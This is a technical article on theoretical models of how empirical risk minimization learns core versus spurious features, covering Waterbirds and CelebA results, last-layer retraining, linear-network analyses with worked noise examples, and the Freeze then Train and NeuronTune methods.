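# Theoretical models of empirical risk minimization that learns core features but weights them wrongly

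## Core features, spurious features and what it means to learn them

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but not elsewhere. Classifiers readily learn such patterns. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays have relied on metal tokens specific to one hospital, and networks for comparing sentences have treated the word "never" as a sign that one sentence contradicts the other. Since about 2022, theorists have studied how this happens using mathematical models simple enough to analyse training step by step. Much of that work concerns a claim that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued for in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that training often does find the feature that determines the label but gives it the wrong weight in the network's final layer.

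Standard training has the technical name empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given N training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, ERM looks for the parameters W that make the average loss smallest:

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i f(x_i;W)\big),\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

Here f is the classifier's score, and its sign is the prediction. The logistic loss ℓ is large when the sign is wrong and falls towards zero as a score with the correct sign grows in magnitude. Every example counts equally, so using a pattern that holds for 95 examples in 100 lowers the average loss a great deal, even if the pattern fails on the other five.

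### Waterbirds

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

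Kind of bird and kind of background together define four groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 | 642 |
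| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The background agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. The majority share p is the fraction of training examples in the majority groups, here 4,555 of 4,795, or 0.95. At p = 1/2 there is no spurious correlation, and at p = 1 the background agrees with the label in every training example.

The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) call a feature core if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in training and at test time, and spurious otherwise. The background is spurious by this definition because 85% of training images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 22% of test images with a water background. Waterbirds also make up 22% of the whole test set, so the background carries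 no information about the label at test time.

Whether a background is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also had a network classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature, and the network relied on the bird. Its accuracy was 77.4% in the worst group of ordinary test images and 93.1% when the birds were removed.

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst, which can be far below the average. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions and 0% on both minority groups. The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues did better, with 97.3% on average (weighted by the training proportions) and 60.0% in the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so a network can misclassify 40% of them and lose only half a percentage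 point of average accuracy. The same networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but whatever they used to fit those 56 did not generalize reliably to new ones.

### Two diagnoses

A deep classifier can be split into two parts. Most of its layers turn the input x into a vector φ(x), the representation. In ResNet-50, the image network that most Waterbirds experiments use, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer computes a linear score from it, w·φ(x) + b. Researchers had often proposed new training objectives for the whole network without asking which part was at fault. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* whether the network learns the wrong features, or learns good ones and then fails to find the best linear predictor on top of them.

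Suppose the core feature c and the spurious feature s each equal +1 or −1, and c always equals the label. If the network has not learned the core feature, φ(x) contains s and nothing that depends on c. Changing the last layer can't fix this, so the earlier layers have to change too. If the network has learned the core feature but underweights it, φ(x) = (c, s) and ERM has produced weights of, say, (1, 3). The score is then c + 3s. A majority example has s = c, so its score is 4c and it is classified correctly. A minority example has s = −c, so its score is −2c and it is misclassified. Changing the weights to (1, 0) corrects every minority example without changing the earlier layers.

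Kirichenko and colleagues found something close to this additive behavior in a real network. They gave a model trained on Waterbirds the complete image, the bird alone and the background alone. The score for the complete image was roughly the sum of the other two, as if the network processed the bird and background almost separately and added the results at the end.

### Last-layer retraining

If the fault lies in the last layer, refitting that layer should cure it. Last-layer retraining works as follows in the version of Kirichenko and colleagues, which they call deep feature reweighting:

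1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and throw the last one away.
3. Take a small set of other examples in which all groups are equally large, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and compute the frozen representation of each.
4. Rescale each entry of the representation to mean zero and unit variance, then fit a logistic regression from representation to label, with a penalty that pushes the weights of useless entries to zero.

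They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. For Waterbirds the balanced data come from the validation set, where the smallest of the four groups has 133 images, so each fit uses about 530 images.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The improvement on two text datasets was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7% and from 55.6% to 70.1%. Retraining also made the results less sensitive to training settings. Across eight settings of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it, so most of the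 difference between good and bad ERM runs was in the last layer.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ERM with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average and needs group labels for all the training data. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy and ERM reached 68.8%. After last-layer retraining, group DRO reached 90% and ERM 91.1%. If group DRO had learned a better representation of birds, its lead should have survived the retraining, so its advantage seems to have come mostly from a better last layer.

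The gains from retraining the last layer come mostly from the balanced data. Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the training and retraining sets separately and found that retraining significantly improved on ERM only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. Refitting the last layer on fresh but equally skewed examples does little, so the procedure has no special ability to remove bias. It is useful for diagnosis because it shows what a linear map can get out of a representation when the shortcut no longer helps fit the data.

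### Four meanings of "learned"

The claim that ERM learns core features depends on the word "learns", and authors in this field use it for four different things.

Theorists who follow the weights through training use "learning a feature" to mean that the weights grow along that feature's direction. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, represent the core feature by a unit vector $v_c$ and track the inner product $\langle w_j, v_c\rangle$, the component of neuron j's weight vector along the core feature. In their model this component is still about as small as its random starting value when the spurious component has become large, and they conclude that the network "almost does not learn" the core feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution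 Generalization*, use "learn" in the same sense. They write each weight vector as its starting value plus a multiple of the core direction, a multiple of the spurious direction and some noise, and the two multiples measure how far the network has learned each feature.

When experimenters say a network has learned a feature, they usually mean that the feature is decodable, so a linear map fitted on the frozen representation can recover it. Izmailov and colleagues judge representations this way, using last-layer retraining. They also fit a second linear map to predict the spurious attribute, which lets them measure how well each feature can be decoded from any network.

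Ye and colleagues apply a stricter standard to retraining, requiring near-optimal error. For a network with first-layer weights W, they define the test loss as the smallest squared error that any last layer b can reach on test data, and compare it with the smallest error that any linear predictor can reach from the raw input. A feature may be decodable well above chance while the test loss is still far above that linear minimum.

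In the last sense, learning the core feature means relying on it. The network, using the last layer trained by ERM, predicts according to the core feature when it conflicts with the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy before any retraining measures this.

How well a last layer can recover a core feature depends on the feature's scale relative to the noise, not on its scale alone. Suppose a core feature c equals +1 or −1 and always matches the label, and one coordinate of the representation holds it at scale 0.01, so z = 0.01c. A last layer with a weight of 100 on z recovers c exactly, so the small scale does no harm, and the rescaling step of last-layer retraining would remove it anyway. Now suppose the same coordinate also contains noise with standard deviation 0.1, so z = 0.01c + 0.1ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The weight of 100 turns this into c + 10ε. The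 sign of z matches c with probability Φ(0.01/0.1) = Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. No other weight does better, because any weight multiplies signal and noise equally.

A least-squares fit would choose a weight w of about 0.99 rather than 100, because that minimizes the expected squared error, (0.01w − 1)² + (0.1w)². The error at that weight is 0.99, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero, so the fit makes almost no use of the feature.

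The table below extends the example. The weight component that produces z starts training at 0.01. A second coordinate holds the spurious feature s at scale 1 without noise. The refit uses balanced data, where s does not help predict the label.

| Core coordinate after training | ERM's last-layer weights (core, spurious) | Growth of the component | Accuracy after refit | Near the optimum (100%)? | Worst-group accuracy before refit |
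|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c, no noise | 1, 3 | none | 100% | yes | 0% |
| 0.01c, noise 0.1 | 1, 3 | none | 54% | no | 0% |
| 0.1c, noise 0.1 | 1, 3 | tenfold | 84% | no | 0% |
| c, noise 0.1 | 1, 3 | hundredfold | 100% | yes | 0% |
| c, noise 0.1 | 3, 1 | hundredfold | 100% | yes | 100% |

If we judge learning by reliance, the first four networks are equally bad, and none has learned anything about birds. If we judge it by growth, the two networks at scale 0.01 have learned nothing, yet after a refit one is perfect and the other is nearly worthless. Kirichenko and colleagues' claim describes the network with the core coordinate at full scale and the weights 1 and 3. A proof that the core component barely grows does not by itself refute that claim, because a clean coordinate at scale 0.01 would give the same retraining result.

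### Decodable before training

In that last case, the coordinate at 0.01 was present before training, and a refit recovers it perfectly. So in the experiments too, being able to decode a feature after training does not show that the model learned it during training.

Width is one common way for a network to hold a feature it never learned from the dataset in question, because weak random traces of the feature in many neurons can add up to a readable one. Suppose 2,048 coordinates of an untrained network each hold c at scale 0.01, each with its own independent noise of 0.1. Their sum has a signal of about 20.5 and a noise of about 4.5, and its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. This is a best case, since the noise in real representations is partly shared between coordinates and a refit on a few hundred images can only estimate the right combination.

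The other way is pretraining, and it matters a great deal for Waterbirds. The usual networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with many birds in it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked what happens without each ingredient:

| Representation | Waterbirds, worst group after refit | CelebA, worst group after refit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, no training on the dataset | 88.7% | 73.1% |
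| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining supplied most of what the refit recovers, and ERM training on the dataset added about four points. The 4,795 training images were too few for a randomly initialized network to learn much about birds. On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, the network learned a good representation of hair colour without pretraining, despite the spurious correlation. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ERM learns core features, although Waterbirds is cited more often.

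A further test trained networks from random weights on "Dominoes" images, which pair an easy picture on top (a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature) with a harder one below (the core feature). The baseline was a network trained only on the top halves. With its last layer refit on complete images, it classified the lower picture correctly 92.5% of the time for handwritten digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. A network can evidently encode a lot about a feature that was absent from its training. Networks trained on complete images with p = 0.95 or 0.99 beat the baseline in all three cases. With p = 1, they beat it only for digits, at 99%.

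Measuring what ERM training contributes therefore requires comparing the same network's refit accuracy before and after training. Rosenfeld and colleagues made this comparison for networks facing a new test domain and found that refitting the last layer on the pretrained features did not ensure good performance, which suggests that training does contribute. Ye and colleagues, working with Dominoes images and ImageNet weights, found that ERM training raised refit accuracy when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one and lowered it when the core feature was noisier, so training can leave a network with a worse representation of the core feature than it had before.

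### The thesis and two theoretical answers

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen constructed datasets on which networks failed to represent some predictive features, and Shah and colleagues showed that networks may base their predictions entirely on the simplest feature available. Kirichenko and colleagues replied that such predictions understate what a network has learned. An ImageNet-pretrained network trained on Waterbirds at p = 1, with no minority images, scored 38.4% on the worst group of the ordinary test set but 94% when the birds were shown on plain grey, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. In this view, spurious correlations mostly distort the weights on the features and hardly affect the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed for exceptions when a perfect correlation is combined with a very large gap in difficulty between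 the two features.

Theorists have given two answers. One is to accept the thesis and work out what follows. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each domain distorts a shared set of underlying variables in its own way, and that the frozen features of a trained network are a simple function of those variables. Under these assumptions, they show how to correct the linear predictor for the distortion and prove that the corrected predictor has the best possible worst-case performance over a certain set of test domains. Their theorem covers only the predictor. They assume, based on their experiments, that ERM learns good enough features.

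In other models, how well ERM learns the core feature depends on the data, though the models differ on which properties matter. In the model of Ye and colleagues, ERM learns the core feature well only if that feature has less noise than the spurious one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) points to the strength of the correlation and the complexity of the two features, based on experiments where labels are Boolean functions of the input. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that an easier spurious feature makes the core feature emerge later, for a network whose core feature is the exclusive-or of two input coordinates. In its experiments, the spurious feature also remains in the network after the core feature emerges, which fits the idea that both features are present for the last layer to reweight.

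Chen and colleagues take a position between these two. They prove that ERM learns both features at once, and learns the spurious one faster if its correlation with the label is stronger. They offer this as the reason retraining a classifier on unbiased data works so well. Deng and colleagues use the same definition of "learned" and a similar network, but prove that the core feature hardly grows until the spurious one has taken over. The two results do not contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the strength of the features and the activation function. Both models share the limitation that the output weights are fixed and only the layer below is trained, so neither has a last layer that ERM could weight wrongly. Ye and colleagues avoid this limitation by using a linear network with two trainable layers, the second of which they refit on test data.

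## Linear networks: how noise sets the mixture of features

The model of Ye and colleagues is about the simplest in which ERM can learn the core feature but give it the wrong weight, a mistake that last-layer retraining can repair. The network is linear, so a reader can work through most of the model by hand. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that theorists study linear networks because the loss is still non-convex and the training dynamics are still nonlinear, as in ordinary deep networks, but the mathematics is tractable.

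### The data and the network

Each input has a core part $x_1$ and a spurious part $x_2$, both row vectors. The label y is a real number here rather than a class:

$$y=x_1\beta+\varepsilon_c,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}y\,\gamma^\top+\varepsilon_s & \text{in training}\\ \varepsilon_s & \text{at test}\end{cases}$$

β and γ are fixed directions of length 1, and the noise terms are independent with mean zero. The core noise $\varepsilon_c$, with variance $\eta_c^2$, is the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict, for instance because an annotator mislabelled some birds. The spurious noise $\varepsilon_s$, with variance $\eta_s^2$ in every direction, is the amount by which the spurious feature strays from the label. In the test domain the spurious part is noise alone.

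Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of data, with one core variable and one spurious variable, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to show that least squares weights the spurious variable differently in different domains. When the spurious noise variance is 1, the weight is 10/11 in a domain with core noise variance 10 and 20/21 in a domain with core noise variance 20. Regression on the core variable alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains.

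The network is f(x) = xWb. The matrix W turns the input into a representation with m hidden units, and the vector b is the last layer. Predictions depend only on the product v = Wb, but the quality of the representation depends on W. Training minimizes the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on unlimited data. Retraining then refits b on unlimited data from the test domain. The lowest mean squared error any predictor can reach at test is $\eta_c^2$, and a predictor reaches it with weights β on the core part of the input and zero on the spurious part.

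### ERM averages two noisy readings

On training data, each part of the input gives a reading of the label. The core reading is $x_1\beta=y-\varepsilon_c$. The spurious reading is $x_2\gamma=y+\varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_s$ now stands for the noise along γ. With weight a on the core reading and c on the spurious one, the prediction error is

$$a\,x_1\beta+c\,x_2\gamma-y=(a+c-1)\,x_1\beta-(1-c)\,\varepsilon_c+c\,\varepsilon_s .$$

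The three terms are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances. Choosing a = 1 − c removes the first term. What remains is $(1-c)^2\eta_c^2+c^2\eta_s^2$, which is smallest when the core weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

and the spurious weight is 1 − α. Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of W and b has a lower training loss. The same rule applies to averaging two thermometers. If one has an error variance of 1 and the other 4, the best average gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

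Adding the spurious reading lowers the training error from $\eta_c^2$ to $\alpha\eta_c^2$ unless the core noise is exactly zero. ERM therefore learns a mixture that fits the training domain but not the test domain, where the spurious reading is useless.

Gradient flow does reach this mixture. Writing v* for the best training weights and H for the matrix $\mathbb{E}[x^\top x]$, the product v = Wb moves according to

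$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\big(WW^\top+\|b\|^2 I\big)\,H\,(v^*-v).$$

As long as b is not zero, the matrix in brackets is positive definite and v stops moving only at v*. Ye and colleagues have to assume that v stays away from zero throughout, because the flow could otherwise stall there.

The formula assumes that the spurious feature follows the label even when the label is wrong. For example, if a hospital marks X-rays according to the doctor's diagnosis, the mark matches the diagnosis even when the doctor is mistaken, so it helps predict the recorded label beyond what the image shows. If the mark instead depends only on what is visible in the image, it adds no information about the label, and α = 1. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in this second case, where the spurious feature correlates with the core feature but gives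 no further information about the label, and shows that without regularization the expected reliance on the spurious feature is exactly zero.

That protection disappears once the regression penalizes large weights. For example, if a core and a spurious variable each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the label depends only on the core variable, least squares gives them weights of 1 and 0. A squared penalty of strength 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting weight between two correlated variables reduces the sum of squared weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that gives the best accuracy in the training domain lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty.

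### What retraining has to pay for

Consider a network with one hidden unit. After training, the unit holds the core reading with weight α and the spurious reading with weight 1 − α, up to a common scale, and the last layer is a single number k. At test the prediction is

$$k\,\big[\alpha\,x_1\beta+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s\big].$$

Setting k = 1/α brings the core weight back to 1, but it also scales up the spurious noise in the same unit to weight $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. This noise adds $\eta_c^4/\eta_s^2$ to the error, so the total error is $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the optimum.

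Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues gives the same factor for wider networks. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, then at any training time t

$$\text{test error after retraining}\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\Big)\eta_c^2+O(1/t).$$

The proof rescales ERM's last layer by the factor that restores the core weight, as in the one-unit case. When the core noise is much smaller than the other noise, the result is close to the best possible. The bound weakens gradually as the core noise grows relative to the other noise, reaching twice the optimum when the two are equal and continuing to weaken beyond that point.

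Theorem 2 covers networks whose core noise is larger than their spurious noise. As training time goes to infinity, the ratio of the retrained error to the optimum is at least

$$1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{2\eta_s^2}\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{1}{2\eta_s^2\,\|\Sigma^{-1}\|\,\|W_1^{\dagger}\|^2}\Big),$$

where Σ is the covariance of the core part, $W_1$ is the block of W that acts on the core part, and $W_1^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse is large when some combination of hidden units contains little of the core part. So the lower bound grows with the noise ratio for as long as the second factor holds up. It cannot grow without limit, since a last layer of zeros is always available and has an error of $\eta_c^2$ plus the variance of $x_1\beta$.

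The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Training and retraining data are unlimited, so neither memorization nor estimation error plays a part.
- The label is linear in the core part, the loss is the squared error, and training is gradient flow from a standard random initialization.
- The core signal is strong. β lies in the span of the k leading eigenvectors of Σ, whose eigenvalues exceed both noise variances, and the network has many more hidden units than k but far fewer than the input has coordinates.
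- For Theorem 1, v stays away from zero.
- For Theorem 2, $W_1$ has full column rank at the end of training, which requires at least as many core coordinates as hidden units.

Theorem 2 relies heavily on the rank condition. Under this condition, the only last layer that recovers β is ERM's own last layer multiplied by 1/α, which includes all the accompanying noise. A refit therefore leaves either the core weight too small or the spurious noise too large.

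### Two worked cases

Let the core signal $x_1\beta$ have variance 1. The table compares a clean core feature with a noisy one for the network with a single hidden unit. Errors are mean squared errors.

| | Clean core | Noisy core |
|---|---|---|
| Core noise variance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Spurious noise variance | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ERM's weight on the core feature, α | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Training error | 0.008 | 0.010 |
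| Test error before retraining | 0.052 | 1.18 |
| Test error after retraining | 0.0125 | 1.11 |
| Best possible test error | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Retrained error relative to the best | 1.25 | 4.4 |

The training errors are almost the same, so the training loss doesn't reveal the difference. When the core feature is clean, retraining removes most of the damage. The refit multiplies the unit by about 1.25, which raises the core weight to nearly 1 and the spurious weight from 0.2 to 0.25. The increase in the spurious weight does little harm.

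With a noisy core feature, full recovery would require multiplying the unit by 26, which would put a weight of 25 on the spurious noise and raise the error to 26 times the optimum. The best refit multiplies the unit by only about 3.6. This gives a core weight of just 0.14 and an error of 1.11, barely better than the 1.25 from always predicting zero. Theorem 2 is loose here, since it guarantees a ratio of only about 2 for a unit that starts training from very small weights.

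Refitting an untrained unit that has equal weights on the two parts gives 4.8 times the optimal error in the clean-core case and 1.04 times in the noisy-core case. Refitting after ERM gives 1.25 and 4.4 times the optimal error, respectively, so ERM improved the representation when the core feature was clean and made it much worse when the core feature was noisy.

Adding hidden units does not necessarily help. Gradient flow keeps the matrix $W^\top W-bb^\top$ constant, so if all the weights start near zero, $W^\top W$ ends up close to $bb^\top$. Every unit then has nearly the same mixture of features at a different scale, and the slight differences between mixtures make it hard for the last layer to isolate the core feature. This would be easy if the mixtures were clearly different. For example, if one unit has core and spurious weights (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.7, 0.3), three times the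 first minus twice the second is (1, 0).

### Changing the noise in real images

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on Dominoes images, in which the vehicle (a car or truck) was the core feature and the handwritten digit the spurious one. They flipped 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the vehicle labels and, independently, of the digit labels, then joined vehicles and digits whose resulting labels matched. For each of the 25 combinations, they refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 before and after ERM training and measured accuracy on correctly labelled images.

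ERM training raised refit accuracy by 6.7 percentage points at one extreme, where the core noise was below the spurious noise, and lowered it by 12 points at the other. The trend held along every row and column of the grid.

The researchers could vary only the core noise on Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the spurious noise stayed at 5%, the share of birds on the wrong background. ERM training improved worst-group accuracy after the refit by 1.8 points with no core noise, but it was already harmful at 6% core noise and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points at 10%. CelebA fits the pattern less neatly, since ERM training still helped by 0.5 points at 10% core noise, down from 2.5 points at zero, even though the researchers had removed images until the spurious noise was about 6%.

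The one-unit model may explain this. Training pushes the ratio of core to spurious weight towards $\eta_s^2/\eta_c^2$, whatever the ratio was at the start, so the break-even point is at equal noise only if the network starts with equal core and spurious weights. ImageNet weights already separate birds well but hair colours less well, so training on CelebA can add more and does harm only at a higher level of core noise.

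Waterbirds raises a harder problem for the model. Ye and colleagues assign the original dataset a core noise of 0%, so the formula gives α = 1. ERM should then ignore the background entirely, leaving retraining nothing to fix, but real ERM networks rely heavily on the background. Core noise could instead include whatever the network fails to recognize about the bird, but that quantity depends on the network and the amount of data, and it can't be determined from the labels.

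### Freeze then Train

Labels cause the trouble in the noisy-core case, because a feature that predicts them slightly worse than its rival loses nearly all its weight. Ye and colleagues therefore propose to choose some of the features without using labels. Their method, Freeze then Train, works as follows:

1. Take a pretrained network and run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, on its representations of the training images. Keep enough directions to fill a quarter of the final representation, and freeze them.
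2. Train a second copy of the network by ERM to supply the remaining three quarters, together with a last layer that reads both parts.
3. Refit the last layer on data from the test domain.

In the linear model, this method provably reaches the optimal test error as training time grows, for almost every combination of noise levels, provided the frozen part has more than k directions. PCA produces a vector with core and spurious weights in one proportion, and ERM produces a predictor with them in another, so the last layer can subtract one from the other to cancel the spurious parts.

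In the noisy-core case above, PCA gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1.14 and ERM in the ratio 1 : 25. Adding 1.05 times the PCA vector to −1.24 times the ERM vector gives exactly (1, 0). PCA alone would have an error of 1.05 times the optimum in the noisy-core case and 5 times the optimum in the clean-core case, roughly the reverse of ERM, so keeping both vectors covers both cases.

The gains on Waterbirds follow this pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the refit.

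| Core noise | ERM | Freeze then Train | PCA features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Mean of six noise levels | 91.4% | 93.1% | 92.9% |

Freeze then Train loses half a point with clean labels and gains almost five with 10% noise. PCA features alone do nearly as well on average, so much of the benefit on this dataset comes from preserving the features learned from ImageNet. On CelebA, Freeze then Train averages 94.5%, ERM 94.2% and PCA features alone 92.2%. Over the 25 Dominoes settings, Freeze then Train beats ERM by 4.1 points on average.

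Ye and colleagues also tested three standard datasets, each with images from four domains, by training on three domains and refitting the last layer on the fourth. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1% on PACS, from 76.6% to 79.4% on Office-Home and from 83.3% to 85.6% on VLCS. They note that the method will not work if PCA is applied to a randomly initialized network, and that it may do no better than ERM if label-free training also fails to extract the core feature.

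### Minority examples and balanced retraining data

In the original model the spurious feature never points the wrong way in training. It is noisy, but there is no minority group. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, a paper from a different research group, added one. In their version the spurious part is $s\,y\,\gamma+\varepsilon_s$, where s is +1 with probability p, the majority share, and −1 otherwise. They give ERM's spurious weight as

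$$\frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

and the core weight as 1 minus this. At p = 1 these are the weights of Ye and colleagues. A further lemma states that after last-layer retraining the spurious weight follows the same formula, with p now the majority share of the retraining data. Balanced data, with p = 1/2, send it to zero. Retraining data as skewed as the training data leave it where it was.

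The formula needs a correction for values of p between 1/2 and 1. Zheng and colleagues bound the errors of the majority and minority groups separately and then minimize the sum of the bounds, but no single core weight meets both bounds at once. Solving the least-squares problem directly, with S for the variance of the core signal, gives

$$\frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2+4p(1-p)\,S}.$$

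The extra term vanishes at p = 1, and both formulas give a spurious weight of zero at p = 1/2, so the conclusion about balanced data still holds. The formulas differ substantially between these values. With the noisy-core values and p = 0.95, the published formula gives a spurious weight of 0.87 and the exact one gives 0.50, so a 5% minority reduces the spurious weight much more than the published formula predicts.

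The lemma agrees with what Hill and colleagues measured in real networks, where the balance of the retraining set accounted for most of the benefit of retraining. With the amount of data and the group balance held equal, the worst-group accuracies of ERM and last-layer retraining had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Hill and colleagues also found that two retraining methods that use no group labels, which had seemed to be exceptions, work mainly by indirectly making the groups more balanced. One balances only the classes, and the other gives more weight to examples that the ERM network gets wrong.

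Zheng and colleagues' lemma also assumes that the last layer can set the spurious weight freely, which a single shared unit does not allow. Suppose the clean-core network, trained at p = 1, has its one unit refit on balanced data in which the spurious feature keeps its full strength but has a random sign. The spurious weight is then about 0.23 instead of zero, and the error is 7.2 times the optimum. The error was 1.25 times the optimum in the test domain of Ye and colleagues, because the spurious signal had disappeared there and only its noise remained. That domain resembles Waterbirds images with plain grey backgrounds, whereas the balanced sets used for retraining still contain lakes and forests. The guarantee of Ye and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence for last-layer retraining in practice than it first appears.

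*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that single units in the final representation of convolutional networks often encode both core and spurious information, so retraining the last layer cannot suppress one without affecting the other. Part of this mixing comes from averaging each feature map over all image positions. The paper replaces that average with an attention layer, which can pick out the positions that hold the core feature, and trains it together with the last layer after the original training.

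Zheng and colleagues' method, NeuronTune, sets the mixed units to zero and refits the last layer. It identifies them as the units that are more active on misclassified examples of a class than on correctly classified ones. Using half the validation images to find the units and the other half for the refit, it reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Multiplying the same units by 0.2 instead gave 71.5%, no better than leaving them alone (73.0%). Only complete removal makes a difference because the last layer can undo any other rescaling of a unit.

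### What a linear network leaves out

A feature's scale has no lasting effect in this model either. If the spurious part of every input were ten times larger, noise included, ERM would end with a spurious weight one tenth the size and make the same predictions. Real classifiers do prefer large-scale features, but explaining this requires something the model lacks, such as limited data or a penalty on the weights. Because the model assumes unlimited data, it also cannot reproduce the memorization of minority examples that evidently occurred in the networks of Sagawa and colleagues.

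The order in which a linear network learns its features hardly affects the final predictor, because the product Wb ends at the same mixture whichever feature grows faster early on. The growth rates that theorists compute for nonlinear activations therefore have no counterpart in that predictor. The linear model also lacks the strong form of suppression described in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, where the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it through interactions that are absent when a network learns the XOR function alone.

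Most importantly, features in a linear network can differ in how hard they are to learn only through noise. *Complexity Matters* found that simpler spurious features slow down the learning of core features, but a linear network cannot model this difference in complexity because it can represent only linear features. If the label is the exclusive-or of two independent, evenly split ±1 inputs, neither input alone correlates with the label, and the best linear weight on each is zero. The predictor then lacks the core feature whether or not there is a spurious feature, even without noise.

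## Why the last layer favours the spurious feature: margins and scale

The linear network's insensitivity to the scale of its features depends on squared error and unlimited data. Most classifiers instead minimize the logistic loss on a finite training set. Their last layer can then rely heavily on the spurious feature, even when the representation already contains a core feature that separates the classes perfectly.

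### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector w already puts every training example on the correct side. The margin of example i is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, which is its score counted as positive when the prediction is right. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow forever. Only their direction settles. Once the margins are large, the loss on an example is about $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, the solution of

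$$\min_w\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Gradient descent therefore tends toward the solution with the smallest weights among those that separate the training examples. A feature at scale 5 needs a weight of 0.2 to contribute 1 to the score, which adds 0.04 to the squared norm of the weights. A feature at scale 1 needs a weight of 1 to contribute as much, which adds 1 to the squared norm.

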